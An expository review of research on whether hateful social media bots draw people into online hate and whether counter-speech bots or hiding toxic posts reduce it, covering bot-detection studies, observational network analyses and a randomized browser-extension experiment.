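# Do Hateful Bots Draw People into Online Hate, and Can Counter-Speech Bots Reduce It?

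## Two questions about bots and online hate

A bot is a social media account whose posts come wholly or mostly from software. Some bots carry a label and post weather warnings or football scores, while others pass for people. Hate speech attacks or demeans people because of a group they belong to, such as a religion, an ethnicity or a sex. Some people have built bots to spread it, and others have built bots to argue against it, partly because deleting hateful posts, the usual remedy, works badly on its own. Jahani, Kolic and colleagues (2026) give three reasons for this in *Celebrity messages reduce online hate and limit its spread*: hateful posts can spread before anyone reviews them, platforms enforce their rules unevenly across languages, and automatic filters miss less obvious hate while removing harmless posts.

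Hateful bots and counter-speech bots matter little unless they change what people do, which is harder to show than that they exist. In *Hateful People or Hateful Bots?*, Albadi, Kurdi and Mishra (2019) estimated that bots had written about 11 percent of the hateful tweets in a sample of Arabic tweets about religion, but this count could not show whether anyone had noticed the tweets. They left two questions for later researchers. The first was whether hateful tweets from bots "influence/encourage humans to participate in such discourse" by liking, retweeting or writing hateful tweets. The second was whether "good" bots that promote tolerance could reduce online hate, and specifically whether they could change what people believe to be the norm and so make them less prejudiced toward other religious groups.

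The narrower question requires more evidence than the broad one. A person can stop posting slurs without changing their views, so a study that only counts posts can answer the question about hate speech but not the one about prejudice.

Albadi and colleagues gave reasons for asking both questions. On tolerance, they cited social psychology research on how far people's prejudices follow the perceived views of those around them. On harmful influence, they cited the 2016 US election, after which Twitter reported that about 1.4 million people had interacted with Russian propaganda accounts. That figure is weaker support than it looks. Twitter (2018) was notifying US users who had followed, liked, retweeted, quoted, mentioned or replied to any of 3,814 accounts linked to the Internet Research Agency, an organisation with ties to the Russian government. A user who replied to accuse an account of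 lying counts the same as one who passed its message on. Twitter also counted automated accounts separately and found 50,258, so the 1.4 million is not a count of people who interacted with bots.

Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) later studied whether the Russian accounts had influenced anyone. In *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, they matched the survey answers of 1,496 American Twitter users to the posts in their timelines. One percent of these users accounted for 70 percent of the exposures, and strong Republicans had about nine times as many as Democrats or independents. The campaign favoured Donald Trump, so it mostly reached people who were already likely to support him. The researchers found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes, polarization or votes. Because they did not run an experiment,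 and "exposure" meant only that a post had appeared in a timeline, the accounts may still have had some effect, but the findings show that a large number of interactions is poor evidence of influence.

### What a yes would require

Hateful bots can draw people into hate only if the bots reach people, seeing hate increases a person's own hateful activity (an effect known as contagion), and this effect also occurs when the hate comes from a bot.

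A bot with hardly any human followers can still reach people if one well-connected person repeats its posts. In the data of Eady and colleagues, most exposure to the Russian accounts came through retweets by ordinary accounts that the users followed, and by election day retweets made up 75 to 80 percent of exposure. Readers may discount a post if they suspect a machine wrote it, but if they don't notice, a bot's insult could work as well as a person's. An experiment that varies how much hate people see without varying who wrote it can measure contagion, but it can't show whether a bot's posts affect people differently from a person's.

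Counter-speech bots might reduce online hate in two ways. A bot's reply might lead the hateful user to post less hate, or it might change the perceived norms of bystanders, meaning people who see the exchange but are neither the author nor the target of the hate. Either effect would be worth having without the other. For example, a reply that only irritates its recipient could still reassure a few hundred onlookers that most people disapprove. But any benefit has to survive at scale and over time. A polite reply from a stranger stops being a novelty and becomes spam when bots post it thousands of times, and a user who behaves for a week may not behave for a year. A reply could also backfire, meaning it has the opposite of the intended effect, as when a user answers a reprimand with more abuse.

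### Terms

Definitions of hate speech vary, and international law has no universal one. The definition in the United Nations' *Understanding hate speech* covers any communication that attacks a person or group, or uses pejorative language about them, because of who they are. Albadi and colleagues used a stricter test for religious hatred, which also required an intention to incite hate, discrimination or violence. Two research teams could therefore report different amounts of hate in the same tweets.

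Many researchers instead measure toxicity, a classifier's score for how rude or disrespectful a text is, because software can score it quickly. One widely used scorer is Perspective, a free Google tool. Perspective API's *How it Works* defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make someone leave a discussion. Perspective scores "identity attack" separately, which is useful because toxicity and hate speech differ. Swearing repeatedly about a referee is toxic but is not hate speech, and a calmly worded argument that members of some faith should not hold office may be hate speech but score low. Kalra (2025), in *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, measured hate more directly by combining Perspective scores with an Indian platform's own label for political posts to find posts attacking the country's Muslim minority. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition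 Period* gives December 31, 2026 as Perspective's last day of service, and the closure will make it harder for later researchers to score new posts on the same scale.

Counter-speech is a message that opposes hate speech without removing it. Jahani and colleagues divide it into direct counter-speech, a public reply to a hateful post, and preventive counter-speech, a message that reaches people likely to post hate before they do. Most counter-speech bots use the direct kind.

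*A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct* (Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren, 1990) distinguishes two kinds of social norm. Descriptive norms are what people believe others commonly do, and injunctive norms are what people believe others approve or disapprove of. The two can differ, as an experiment on littering shows. The researchers put handbills under the windscreen wipers of cars in a hospital garage and watched what 139 returning visitors did with them. When the researchers had strewn the floor with rubbish beforehand, 41 percent dropped the handbill, compared with 11 percent when they had cleaned it. Presumably everyone knew that people disapprove of littering, so the injunctive norm stayed the same while the state of the floor changed the descriptive norm. When an accomplice walked past and dropped a handbill in plain view, the figures were 54 percent on the littered floor and 6 percent on the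 clean one. The researchers attributed this wider gap to the accomplice drawing attention to the floor.

A comment thread full of slurs resembles the littered garage, and it leaves readers with the same impression whether people or software posted the slurs. This is why bots are relevant to both questions. A perceived norm is a belief, and it may be wrong. Whoever controls enough fake or coordinated accounts can make a view look more widely held than it is, without first changing any real person's opinion. This practice is called astroturfing. Hateful bots might do this by accident or by design, and a tolerant bot that passes for an ordinary user does something similar to discourage hate.

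### Observation and experiment

People who see a lot of online hate very probably go on to post more of it, but that would be weak evidence of contagion, because hateful people seek each other out.

Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, start from the question parents ask: if your friend Joey jumped off a bridge, would you jump too? A boy called Ian might jump because Joey inspired him, which is influence. He might jump because the two became friends through a shared love of jumping off bridges, or of thrills in general. This tendency of similar people to form ties is called homophily. Or both might be standing on a bridge that is falling down. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) calls this third case environmental confounding, in which people with ties to each other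 also share surroundings that affect them both. On social media, a terrorist attack could lead two users who follow each other to post abuse about the same religion, without either having influenced the other.

Careful timing does not solve this. Suppose that i follows j. Write Y_j(t−1) for whether j posted hate last week, Y_i(t) for whether i posts it this week, and X_i and X_j for traits that nobody has measured, such as an old grudge against some group. The argument then runs in three steps:

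- j's post last week is a clue to X_j.
- Because people tend to follow others like themselves, X_j is a clue to X_i.
- X_i helps to predict what i posts this week.

So Y_j(t−1) predicts Y_i(t) even if i never reads j's posts. This remains true after controlling for i's own earlier posts. Shalizi and Thomas prove that no amount of such data can separate influence from homophily unless the researcher measures the relevant traits or makes strong assumptions about how they work.

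Eckles and Bakshy (2017), in *Bias and high-dimensional adjustment in observational studies of peer effects*, measured how far a naive comparison can overstate peer influence on a harmless behaviour, sharing links on Facebook. Facebook had randomly chosen a small share of user-and-link pairs and hidden from those users any story about a friend sharing that link. Users who saw such a story went on to share the link 0.130 percent of the time, against 0.019 percent when Facebook hid the story, so seeing a friend share a link made sharing 6.8 times as likely. Eckles and Bakshy then set aside the random control group and compared the exposed users with ordinary users who had not seen the story. This comparison put the effect at 28.5 times, an overestimate of 320 percent. Adjusting for age and gender barely reduced the overestimate.

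Eckles and Bakshy also found that observational estimates can be improved. When they adjusted for how often each user had previously shared links from the same website, the overestimate fell to about 30 percent, and with more than 3,700 measures of past behaviour it nearly vanished. They warn that such adjustments may work less well for rare or new behaviours. Writing hate speech is rare for most users, and few researchers outside the platforms have such detailed records.

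If people are randomly assigned to see a hateful post or not, the two groups will on average hold the same grudges, follow the same sort of people and live through the same news, and they will also be alike in everything that nobody measured. Any later difference between them, beyond what chance would produce, is then an effect of the post. A field experiment does this with people in their ordinary setting, such as a real platform, but its results apply only to the question it was designed to test. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) hid toxic posts from randomly chosen users regardless of who had written them, so their results are evidence about contagion but not about the role of bots.

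### Sizes of effects, and three different acts

Experimenters report their results in several units. Suppose that 10 percent of an untreated group post something hateful in a month, and 8 percent of a treated group do. The effect is a fall of 2 percentage points, or 20 percent of the untreated rate. Both figures are correct, but the second sounds much bigger. Now suppose the experimenter counts rude posts, and the average is 5 per person without treatment and 4 with it. Whether one post fewer is a lot depends on how much people differ to begin with, which the standard deviation (SD) measures. The effect is 0.1 SD if the SD is 10 posts, and 0.5 SD if it is 2. Reporting effects in SDs lets readers compare studies that count different things, but on a platform with millions of users, a small effect in SDs can still mean a great many fewer posts.

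The choice of outcome measure matters as much as the choice of unit. Albadi and colleagues mention liking, retweeting and authoring together, but they are different acts. A like takes a moment. A share carries the post to a new audience, and writing a hateful post takes effort and attaches the writer's name or handle to it. Few studies measure all three. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues combined reactions, posts and reposts into one index of engagement, and scored toxicity only in what users wrote. Jahani and colleagues sent anti-hate videos to users in Nigeria and measured original posts and reposts separately. Hateful original posts fell by 1.3 percent and hateful reposts by 2.6 percent. They used likes only to choose whom to study.

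Likes can also affect the person who receives them. *Testing Hypotheses from the Social Approval Theory of Online Hate* (2025) analyzes 110 million messages from the social network Parler, where users could upvote each other's posts. People whose hateful post had collected more upvotes were slightly less likely to put hate in their next post (an odds ratio of 0.96, where 1 would mean no association). From one week to the next, however, more upvotes were associated with more hate. These results are observational, so all the objections above apply. They do suggest that bots could encourage hate by liking hateful posts, a possibility Albadi and colleagues did not ask about.

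Kalra measured viewing and sharing in an experiment with 8 million users of a TikTok-like Indian platform. The platform replaced the personalised feeds of 2 million randomly chosen users with randomly picked posts. These users saw 27 percent fewer toxic posts but shared only 20 percent fewer, because they became more likely to share the toxic posts they did see. From a model fitted to these data, Kalra estimates that cutting exposure to toxic posts by 1 percent cuts the sharing of them by only 0.16 percent. If that held on Arabic Twitter, and if bots' share of views matched their 11 percent share of hateful tweets, removing every hateful bot would reduce hateful sharing by a little under 2 percent. Both assumptions are shaky, and the estimate leaves out whatever people write themselves.

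## Hateful bots observed on Twitter

Researchers estimated that bots wrote about 11 percent of the hateful tweets in an Arabic sample. This estimate depends on which tweets they counted as hateful and which accounts they counted as bots. Every observational study of hateful bots has to make both choices, and small errors in identifying bots can change the estimate a lot.

### Arabic Twitter

Albadi and colleagues started with 6,000 Arabic tweets they had collected in November 2017 by searching for neutral words for six religious groups. Crowd workers had judged 2,526 of them hateful, including about 60 percent of those that mentioned Jews and 2 percent of those that mentioned Muslims. The tweets came from 4,410 accounts. The researchers left out 543 that Twitter had suspended before the bot study began, which probably lowers the count of bots. They then kept the 1,750 remaining accounts that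 had posted more hateful tweets than harmless ones.

Two members of the team, both native Arabic speakers, then scored 450 of these accounts by hand, from 0 (very unlikely to be a bot) to 5 (very likely). To prepare, they studied the 50 accounts that Botometer, a machine-learning bot detector, rated most likely to be automated, and listed suspicious signs such as tweeting at the same minute of the day, posting strings of random letters, following accounts that had never tweeted, and never replying to anyone. The more signs an account showed, the higher its score. Each account took about 15 minutes. They both scored the same 30 accounts separately and agreed almost perfectly (a weighted kappa of 0.86, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is what chance would produce), so they split the rest between them. Of the 450 accounts, 77 (17 percent) scored 3 or more and were counted as bots.

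The researchers used these scores to train a random forest, a model that averages the predictions of many decision trees. Its inputs included the share of an account's tweets that were replies, how often the account mentioned other users, how many emojis and numbers it used, and what it tweeted about. On accounts held back from training, the model's ranking correlated with the human ranking at 0.74, where 1 would mean the same order. Botometer's correlation was 0.43 on the hand-scored accounts. The researchers then ran the model on the other 1,297 accounts, excluding three that had since been suspended.

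Of the 1,747 accounts, 185 (10.6 percent) were classified as likely bots. They wrote 238 hateful tweets, while people wrote 1,974. That is 1.29 per bot and 1.26 per person, so the average bot in this sample wrote about as many hateful tweets as the average person.

Human scorers found 77 bots among 450 accounts, or about 17 percent, while the model found 108 among the other 1,297, or about 8 percent. The 450 accounts were a representative sample, so the two rates should be close. If the human scorers were right, there were about 300 bots in total rather than 185. A likely reason for the gap is that averaging many trees pulls the model's predictions toward the middle of the scale, so fewer accounts pass the cut-off.

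On average, 76 percent of the bots' tweets were original posts, 17 percent were retweets and 7 percent were replies. The share of replies is low partly because never replying helped give an account a high score. If these figures are roughly right, though, few people met the bots in an argument. They would have come across the hate in a search, under a hashtag or in their own feed. The bots averaged 81,000 followers and the human accounts 7,500, but the standard deviation of 588,000 shows that a few huge accounts make up most of the bots' average, and the researchers suspected that many of the followers were fake. The number of people who read the 238 tweets is unknown.

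Another problem is that people may have written some of the tweets attributed to bots, because the bot label applies to a whole account. About 44 percent of the suspected bots tweeted mainly Islamic prayers and supplications, compared with 21 percent of the human accounts. Many Arabic-speaking users install apps that post prayers or Quranic verses for them, and Albadi and colleagues found 18 such apps in their data. They accept that an account with some automation isn't necessarily a bot, and tried to allow for this in their scoring. But if someone let an app post prayers all week and typed one hateful tweet themselves, that tweet could still be counted as a bot's.

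Whatever they were, the accounts lasted. When the researchers checked in March 2019, Twitter had suspended only 11 percent of them.

### How far to trust a count of bots

A correlation of 0.74 does not tell a reader how many of the 185 accounts were really people. An example with made-up error rates shows why that matters. Suppose that a tool had scored all 1,747 accounts, that it catches 80 percent of bots, and that it wrongly flags 5 percent of people. If B is the true number of bots, the flagged accounts are the bots it catches plus the people it flags by mistake:

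0.80 × B + 0.05 × (1,747 − B) = 185

This simplifies to 0.75 × B = 97.65, so B is about 130. Of the 185 flagged accounts, about 104 would be bots and 81 would be people, and the tool would have missed another 26 bots. A 5 percent error rate leads to this many wrongly flagged people because people outnumber bots by more than twelve to one in this example.

The estimated number of bots also depends heavily on the assumed false-positive rate. If the tool wrongly flags 2 percent of people, the estimate from the same 185 flags is about 192 bots. At 10 percent it is about 15, and at 10.6 percent every flagged account could be a person.

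Real detectors do mistake people for bots, and new, unpopular or devout users may be especially at risk. Albadi and colleagues found that Botometer put 71 percent of the 17 accounts with no more than 100 tweets in the bot half of its scale when human scorers had put them in the human half. This happened to 13 percent of accounts across the whole sample. Having very few followers or following very few accounts also raised the error rate, and the researchers thought that prayer apps did too.

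*Auditing Elon Musk's Impact on Hate Speech and Bots* (Hickey, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023) points out that Botometer scores an account on its latest activity, so a score obtained months after a tweet may not reflect how the account behaved when it posted the tweet. Botometer also cannot score accounts that the platform has banned, which makes past bots look rarer than they were.

Bot studies also share no common definition of a bot, which makes their findings hard to compare, according to a Social Science Research Council review. *Bots and online hate during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Uyheng and Carley, 2020) counts any account that uses at least some automation to achieve an aim on a social network. That definition may well include a religious person who uses an app to post prayers automatically.

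Researchers usually guard against detection errors by making the tools stricter and checking whether their findings hold. Li, Vásárhelyi and Vedres (2024), in *Social bots spoil activist sentiment without eroding engagement*, called an account a bot only if Botometer and at least one of their own models agreed, and then repeated their analyses at several cut-offs. This works well against errors specific to one tool or threshold, but less well against errors the tools share, because someone who tweets at machine-like speed during a protest may look automated to all of them. Li and colleagues classified 48 percent of the accounts in their climate protest data as bots, whereas Hickey and colleagues cite an estimate of 9 to 15 percent for Twitter as a whole. Protests may well attract bots, but the tools may also have flagged busy activists.

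### The Catalan referendum

On 1 October 2017 Catalonia voted on independence from Spain, and violence broke out around the vote. In *Bots increase exposure to negative and inflammatory content in online social systems*, Stella, Ferrara and De Domenico (2018) collected about 3.6 million tweets by 523,000 users from the days around the referendum. Their classifier used ten features of each account's metadata and labeled nearly one in three users as bots. These accounts produced 23.6 percent of all posts.

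To find the core of the conversation, the researchers kept a tie between two users only if one had both retweeted the other and replied to or mentioned them during the period. An algorithm then divided the remaining users, about 12,000, into two camps with as few ties between them as possible. From the camps' hashtags, the researchers identified one as Independentists, who wanted Catalonia to leave Spain, and the other as Constitutionalists, who did not.

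The bots were at the edge of this network. Stella and colleagues measured position with PageRank, a score that is high for an account that receives attention from other well-connected accounts. People scored 1.8 times higher than bots on average. But the bots directed most of their retweets and mentions at the people with the most connections. Accounts that received more interactions from people also tended to receive more from bots, with a rank correlation of 0.62. The correlation disappeared when the researchers rewired the network at random while keeping each account's number of ties the same.

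Stella and colleagues describe this as strategic targeting. The correlation can't show a strategy, because accounts become hubs by being retweeted by people, and a program that simply retweeted whatever was popular would produce the same correlation. Retweeting a hub also sends the hub's post to the bot's own followers and raises the post's public retweet count, but it doesn't put a message in front of the hub's followers.

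Most of what the bots passed on came from people. The bots' retweets and mentions matched the tone that people in each camp used with one another, which was negative among the Independentists and positive among the Constitutionalists. When the team coded 2,413 tweets by hand, they found that bots mainly promoted headlines from news organisations. But only bots used a cluster of hashtags around #sonunesbesties, Catalan for "they are beasts", so they did add some inflammatory material of their own. The anger in the Independentist tweets was mostly about the Spanish government and the police. Abuse of a government is not in itself hate speech, and the study measured positive and negative tone rather than hate.

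Stella and colleagues write that bots "achieved social contagion", meaning that bots endorsed content and sent it to people, exposing them to it. This content included associations between the referendum and words like "fight" and "dictatorship". The term usually has a narrower meaning, which *Human-machine social systems* (Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues, 2024) ties to people taking cues from others. Stella and colleagues did not compare what people wrote before and after a bot mentioned or retweeted them, so their data establish that people were exposed to the content but not firmly that it influenced them.

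If anything, the timing suggests that the bots were reacting to people. The average tone of tweets between people fell from positive to negative on the day of the vote. The bots' retweets and mentions of people also became more negative, but their exchanges with other bots did not. Bots that repeated what people were posting would produce this pattern.

### Climate activists who answered bots

Li and colleagues came closer to measuring influence because they followed the same people over time. They gathered 201,010 tweets about Extinction Rebellion, a climate protest movement, from three weeks in November and December 2019. They picked out 303 people who had replied to or quoted a bot, and compared each person's tweets from the 30 days before and the 30 days after their first encounter with one.

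A before-and-after comparison would mislead if everyone's mood had darkened in those weeks. So the researchers also found 184 users who had tweeted about the protests without interacting with a bot and who had similar profile statistics, such as numbers of posts and followers and follower growth. They then compared the changes in the two groups, a method called difference-in-differences. As an invented example, suppose that average tone, on a scale from −1 to 1, fell from 0.10 to 0.02 among people who met bots and from 0.10 to 0.07 among the matched users. The first group fell by 0.08 and the second by 0.03, so the estimated effect of meeting a bot is a drop of 0.05.

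People who had answered a bot wrote more negative tweets afterwards than the matched users did. This shift was largest among those who had been neutral about the movement. Supporters also became more negative, while opponents did not change. People tweeted more after an exchange with an astroturfing bot, and Li and colleagues estimated the increase at about one tweet for every two encounters. They tweeted less after meeting other kinds of bots, such as spammers.

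The researchers used ChatGPT to rate each user's support for the protests from their tweets, and found no significant change after an encounter with a bot. Seven percent of users who had encountered bots switched sides, compared with 6 percent of the matched users. A bot could therefore worsen someone's mood or prompt an extra angry tweet without changing their opinion.

Matching helps, but it leaves several other explanations open because users with similar profile statistics may still have differed in how angry they were or what they had just read. Someone who answers a stranger's tweet about a protest is probably already angry. Eckles and Bakshy's Facebook results are another reason for caution, because profile statistics are a poor substitute for detailed records of past behaviour.

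Li and colleagues compared people who had answered bots with people who had not. But arguing with anyone, human or bot, might make a person's tweets more negative for a while. To separate that effect from any effect specific to bots, the researchers would have needed a group of users who had got into similar exchanges with people. Even then, some of the "bots" may have been people whom the detector had misclassified.

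Difference-in-differences also assumes that the two groups followed parallel trends before the encounter. A test found no significant difference in trend for either outcome, but the result for tone was close to significant (p = 0.076, against 0.967 for the number of tweets). With groups of 303 and 184, this is weak evidence that the trends in tone were parallel. The researchers say that unmeasured factors may explain part of the gap. They also could not rule out that matched users had met bots before the study began, though this would tend to make the estimated effect too small.

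The same study also analysed timing in more detail. In three of the four bursts of activity, the number of tweets from bots helped to predict how much people would tweet shortly afterwards. But the tone of people's tweets mostly predicted the tone of the bots' tweets, rather than the reverse. *Social bots sour activist sentiment without eroding engagement* (Vedres, 2024), an earlier version of the study, used a different statistical test and concluded that the bots had also been driving the tone. Because the result for tone reversed when the test changed, it isn't reliable.

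### Racism during the pandemic, and ties between protesters

Unlike the Catalan and climate studies, two studies of the COVID-19 pandemic measured hate speech. Uyheng and Carley collected 12 million American and 15 million Philippine tweets from March to May 2020 and found that bot activity was associated with higher levels of hate in both countries, especially in tightly knit communities with few links to others. This finding is equally consistent with bots stirring up hate in such communities and with people building bots for communities that were already hateful.

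In *How Bots Manipulated Online Hate in the Pandemic*, Uyheng and Bellutta (2022) summarise their analysis of tweets about racism from March and August 2020. More bot activity at one moment predicted more hate speech later, although the two were not correlated at the same moment. Uyheng and Bellutta suggest that bots, without being especially hateful themselves, may provoke others by sharing controversial material or by bringing hostile groups into contact. In March, most of the hate came from humans and was aimed at people of Asian descent. By August, more of it came from bots and was aimed at American politicians.

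Bots that react to news faster than people do would also produce the delay. If a politician says something inflammatory, bots might tweet about it within minutes, while people get angry over the following hours. Bot activity would then predict later hate without having caused it, because both would be reactions to the same remark.

*From Xenophobia to Political Confrontation* (Uyheng, Bellutta and Carley, 2020), an earlier analysis of pandemic tweets about racism from the same two months, used software that classified at most about 1.6 percent of tweets in any group as hateful. The software treated any hateful tweet containing an identity word as an attack on that identity, and "president" counted as an identity word. Some of the shift in targets from Asian people to politicians is therefore a shift from hate speech to ordinary political abuse.

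Bots might also do damage without making anyone more hateful. Li, Vasarhelyi and Vedres (2026), in *Social bots weaken activist cohesion*, used retweets among the most active participants in the Black Lives Matter protests of June 2020 to study how ties between people had changed by September. They examined the human contacts around each of 3,291 users and several hundred small communities. People lost more of their ties with one another where more bots had been active during the protests, and the loss was concentrated among supporters of the movement.

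This is again a correlation. The researchers controlled for how closely people were connected in May, before the protests, but apparently not for how closely they were connected at the peak. A circle that was unusually tight for two days in June had more closeness to lose, and might have attracted more bots for the same reason. The study also did not examine whether the content of the bots' tweets mattered. The finding may still be relevant to online hate, because a community that has lost its internal ties may have fewer members who would object to hate when it appears, though none of these studies tested that.

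### Hate and automated accounts on X

Elon Musk bought Twitter, later renamed X, in October 2022, having promised to loosen moderation and defeat spam bots. Hickey and colleagues compared the two months on either side of the purchase and found more hate speech and higher Botometer scores after it. Scores for spammers and fake followers rose among both accounts that had posted hate and ordinary accounts, while scores for astroturfing fell among ordinary accounts. The researchers could not tell whether the higher scores came from bots joining or people leaving.

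Hickey, Fessler and colleagues (2025), in *X under Musk's leadership*, extended the record to cover January 2022 to June 2023. They collected English-language posts that contained slurs and kept those that Perspective rated as toxic. They checked 100 of these at random and found 91 clearly harmful. The weekly number of hateful posts was about 50 percent higher after Musk's purchase, while overall posting rose by 8 percent. Likes on hateful posts rose by 70 percent, compared with 4 percent for ordinary posts. *A Platform Problem* (Cohen, 2025), a university account of the study, reports that posts with transphobic slurs rose by 260 percent, racist posts by 42 percent and homophobic posts by 30 percent.

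These increases cannot simply be attributed to Musk, since the rise in hate began shortly before the purchase. The figures for bots are even less certain. Hickey and colleagues looked for accounts that behaved suspiciously alike, for instance in the hashtags they used or the timing of their reposts, and found no fall in inauthentic activity and possibly a rise. They tracked hate and inauthentic accounts separately, so the study has no figure for X comparable to the 11 percent estimate from Arabic Twitter. A rise in likes also doesn't show that more people approved of hate, because bots can like posts too.

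Keeping such records has become harder. X cut off the researchers' access to its data during the study, which reduced their daily sample for 2023 from 25 minutes of posts to five minutes. Their series ends in June 2023, and Li and colleagues' 2026 paper uses tweets from 2020. The recent publications therefore describe the platform as it was several years ago and provide little evidence of how much hate or how many bots X has now.

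The tweets in the Arabic, Catalan, climate, pandemic and Black Lives Matter studies date from 2017 to 2020, before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Only the X data cover any time after the release, about six months, and they don't separate accounts run by language models from other inauthentic accounts. Li and colleagues warn in their paper on climate activists that language models have made bots almost impossible to tell from people, even for experts.

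The change matters for both counting bots and judging their effects. The Arabic model relied most on how rarely bots replied to or mentioned other users, and also on how seldom they used emojis. An account run by a language model can reply, mention others and use emojis, and it can keep arguing for as long as its opponent does. Such accounts could create many more of the direct exchanges that were associated with a darker mood among climate activists, although experiments are needed to show whether people respond to a machine as they would to a person.

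A detector trained on older bots would probably miss most of the newer ones. In the worked example, a tool that caught 80 percent of bots and wrongly flagged 5 percent of people flagged 185 accounts, which gave an estimate of 130 bots. If the tool caught only 20 percent of bots, the same 185 flags would imply about 650, or more than a third of the hateful accounts.

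## An experiment that hid toxic posts

The observational studies could not separate the effect of seeing hate from differences between people who see a lot of it and people who see little. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues therefore chose at random which users would have toxic posts hidden. They did this with a browser extension, a small program that changes what a web browser displays, so they did not need the platforms' cooperation. In July 2022 they advertised on Twitter for English-speaking adults in the United States who used the site on a desktop computer. Their main sample was the 742 people who installed the extension and were still active two weeks later.

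The advertisements offered gift-card prizes or a report on the user's own social media habits and never mentioned toxicity. Advertising a filter against abuse would have attracted people who already disliked abuse.

### What the extension hid

The extension sent the text of every post, comment and reply that a user loaded on Facebook, Twitter or YouTube to the researchers' server. A free classifier called Detoxify then scored English text for toxicity from 0 to 1. Detoxify had learned from human-rated comments to predict the share of raters who called each one toxic. A score of 0.3 is therefore a prediction that three in ten people would call the text toxic, and does not measure how vicious it is.

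For users in the treatment group, the extension hid everything that scored above 0.3, a low threshold. Developers of such classifiers describe text at 0.3 as "suspect" and recommend 0.7 for research on harassment, so some of the hidden text was probably just blunt. The classifier could also catch insults without rude words. For example, the claim that women are not as smart as men scored 0.63. A ProMarket summary by one of the researchers gives the threshold as 0.2, without explaining the difference.

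On Twitter, the extension typically hid a toxic post in about 0.4 seconds, often before the user had scrolled down to it, and the posts below moved up to close the gap. The platforms' algorithms did not react. The content they selected had an average toxicity score of 0.064 in the treatment group and 0.063 in the control group. The extension removed 6.6 percent of the treatment group's content, which lowered the average score of what those users saw to 0.017, 73 percent below the control group's.

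### Comparing each user with their own past

For the first two weeks, the baseline, the extension only recorded what people saw and wrote. For the next six weeks it hid toxic text from 391 users and went on merely recording for the other 351. The researchers then used difference-in-differences, the method that Li and colleagues applied to climate activists. The method is safer here because chance alone formed the two groups, so there is no reason to expect their behaviour to have drifted apart without the hiding. The researchers fitted this equation:

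Y_it = α_i + δ_t + β × D_it + ε_it

For contagion, Y_it is the average toxicity of what person i wrote on day t of the study. α_i is that person's usual level, δ_t is whatever affected everyone on that day, and ε_it is the remaining variation. D_it is 1 if the extension was hiding posts from that person on that day and 0 otherwise, so β is the effect of hiding posts, which is the change in the treated users' average minus the change in the control group's.

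The baseline makes the estimate more precise because some people are habitually much ruder than others. The researchers compare each user's posts with that user's own earlier ones, so a few very rude people in one group distort the result less.

### What users wrote

Treated users wrote less toxic posts. An approximate 95 percent confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. The researchers report standard errors that account for similarity among each person's posts, and the table uses these.

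| Platform | Average toxicity of users' own posts | Effect of hiding | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 0.037 | −0.011 (−30%) | −0.021 to −0.001 |
| Twitter | 0.075 | −0.019 (−25%) | −0.033 to −0.005 |
| YouTube | 0.081 | −0.037 (−46%) | −0.117 to 0.043 |
| All three | 0.078 | −0.020 (−26%) | −0.034 to −0.006 |

The intervals for the fall are wide, running from about 7 to 44 percent of the average on Twitter and from 3 to 56 percent on Facebook. The Facebook result is less certain because the researchers' main method gives a slightly larger standard error, which puts the lower end of the interval at about zero. Few people commented on YouTube, so the estimate there is of little use. Still, the fall on Facebook and Twitter remained when the researchers changed their rule for who had dropped out and when they allowed for different start dates. A revision that Beknazar-Yuzbashev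 and colleagues posted in May 2026 keeps the finding.

Average toxicity can fall by 25 percent without the number of hateful posts falling by 25 percent. In a set of 100 tweets, a fall of 0.019 in the average could come from two tweets scoring 0 instead of 0.95, or from all of them becoming slightly less toxic. Because the scores measure toxicity rather than hate, the experiment is only indirect evidence about hate.

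The researchers had planned to count likes and retweets as well as analyze what people wrote, but they dropped those counts because nobody can like or retweet a post that the extension has hidden. The analysis also covers only days when a person wrote something. Treated users posted about 0.9 fewer tweets a day from their phones, against an average of 2.8. If they stayed quiet on days when they would otherwise have written angry posts, average toxicity would fall even if nobody wrote more politely.

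Most of the effect came from people whose feeds were more toxic than the median during the baseline. Their own toxicity fell by about 0.035, while other users' fell by 0.005, which is indistinguishable from zero. This is plausible because the extension had more to hide from the first group, and their own toxicity may have had more room to fall.

It is less clear why people wrote less toxic posts. One possibility is that a toxic feed makes abuse seem normal. At the end of the study, 367 participants rated seven comments, and treated users were as likely as the others to call them toxic. This is only weak evidence against the idea, because the sample was small and the researchers asked what participants themselves found toxic, not what they thought other people approved of. A simpler explanation is that insults provoke sharp replies, and users who don't see an insult can't reply to it.

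### Less time on the site, more time elsewhere

Hiding toxic posts also made people use the platforms less. An index combining time spent, posts seen, reactions, advertising clicks and several other measures fell by 0.054 SD. The interval is −0.074 to −0.034 with the main method, but −0.113 to 0.005 with the more cautious standard errors used in the table. Time on Facebook fell by 1.3 minutes a day, or 9 percent (interval 0.5 to 2.1 minutes), and users saw 27 percent fewer advertisements there. Time on Twitter did not clearly change.

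Treated users spent 1.8 more minutes a day (interval 0.2 to 3.4), or 22 percent more, on 38 other social sites where the extension hid nothing. Most of the increase was on other social media, such as Reddit. The extension recorded how long people spent on these sites but not what they wrote, so some of the toxicity that disappeared from Facebook and Twitter may have moved to them.

A survey experiment with 4,120 Americans helps explain why toxic posts hold people's attention. Participants believed they were trying out for a paid job transcribing social media posts. Everyone transcribed a harmless post, then one of four others. One declared hatred of Black people, and its control declared hatred of Mondays. Another used an obscenity and called the reader a moron, and its control called the reader very misguided. A link below the post led to three comments, which participants knew they didn't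 have to open.

People who had seen either toxic post were 6.1 percentage points more likely to open the comments, against an average of 34 percent. The hateful post raised clicks by 9.4 points (interval about 5 to 14). The obscene insult raised them by 2.8 points, which could be chance. Participants rated the hateful post less entertaining than its control, at 24 against 35 on a 100-point scale, so enjoyment does not explain the extra clicks. Opening the comments takes readers to where arguments happen, though it doesn't mean they join in.

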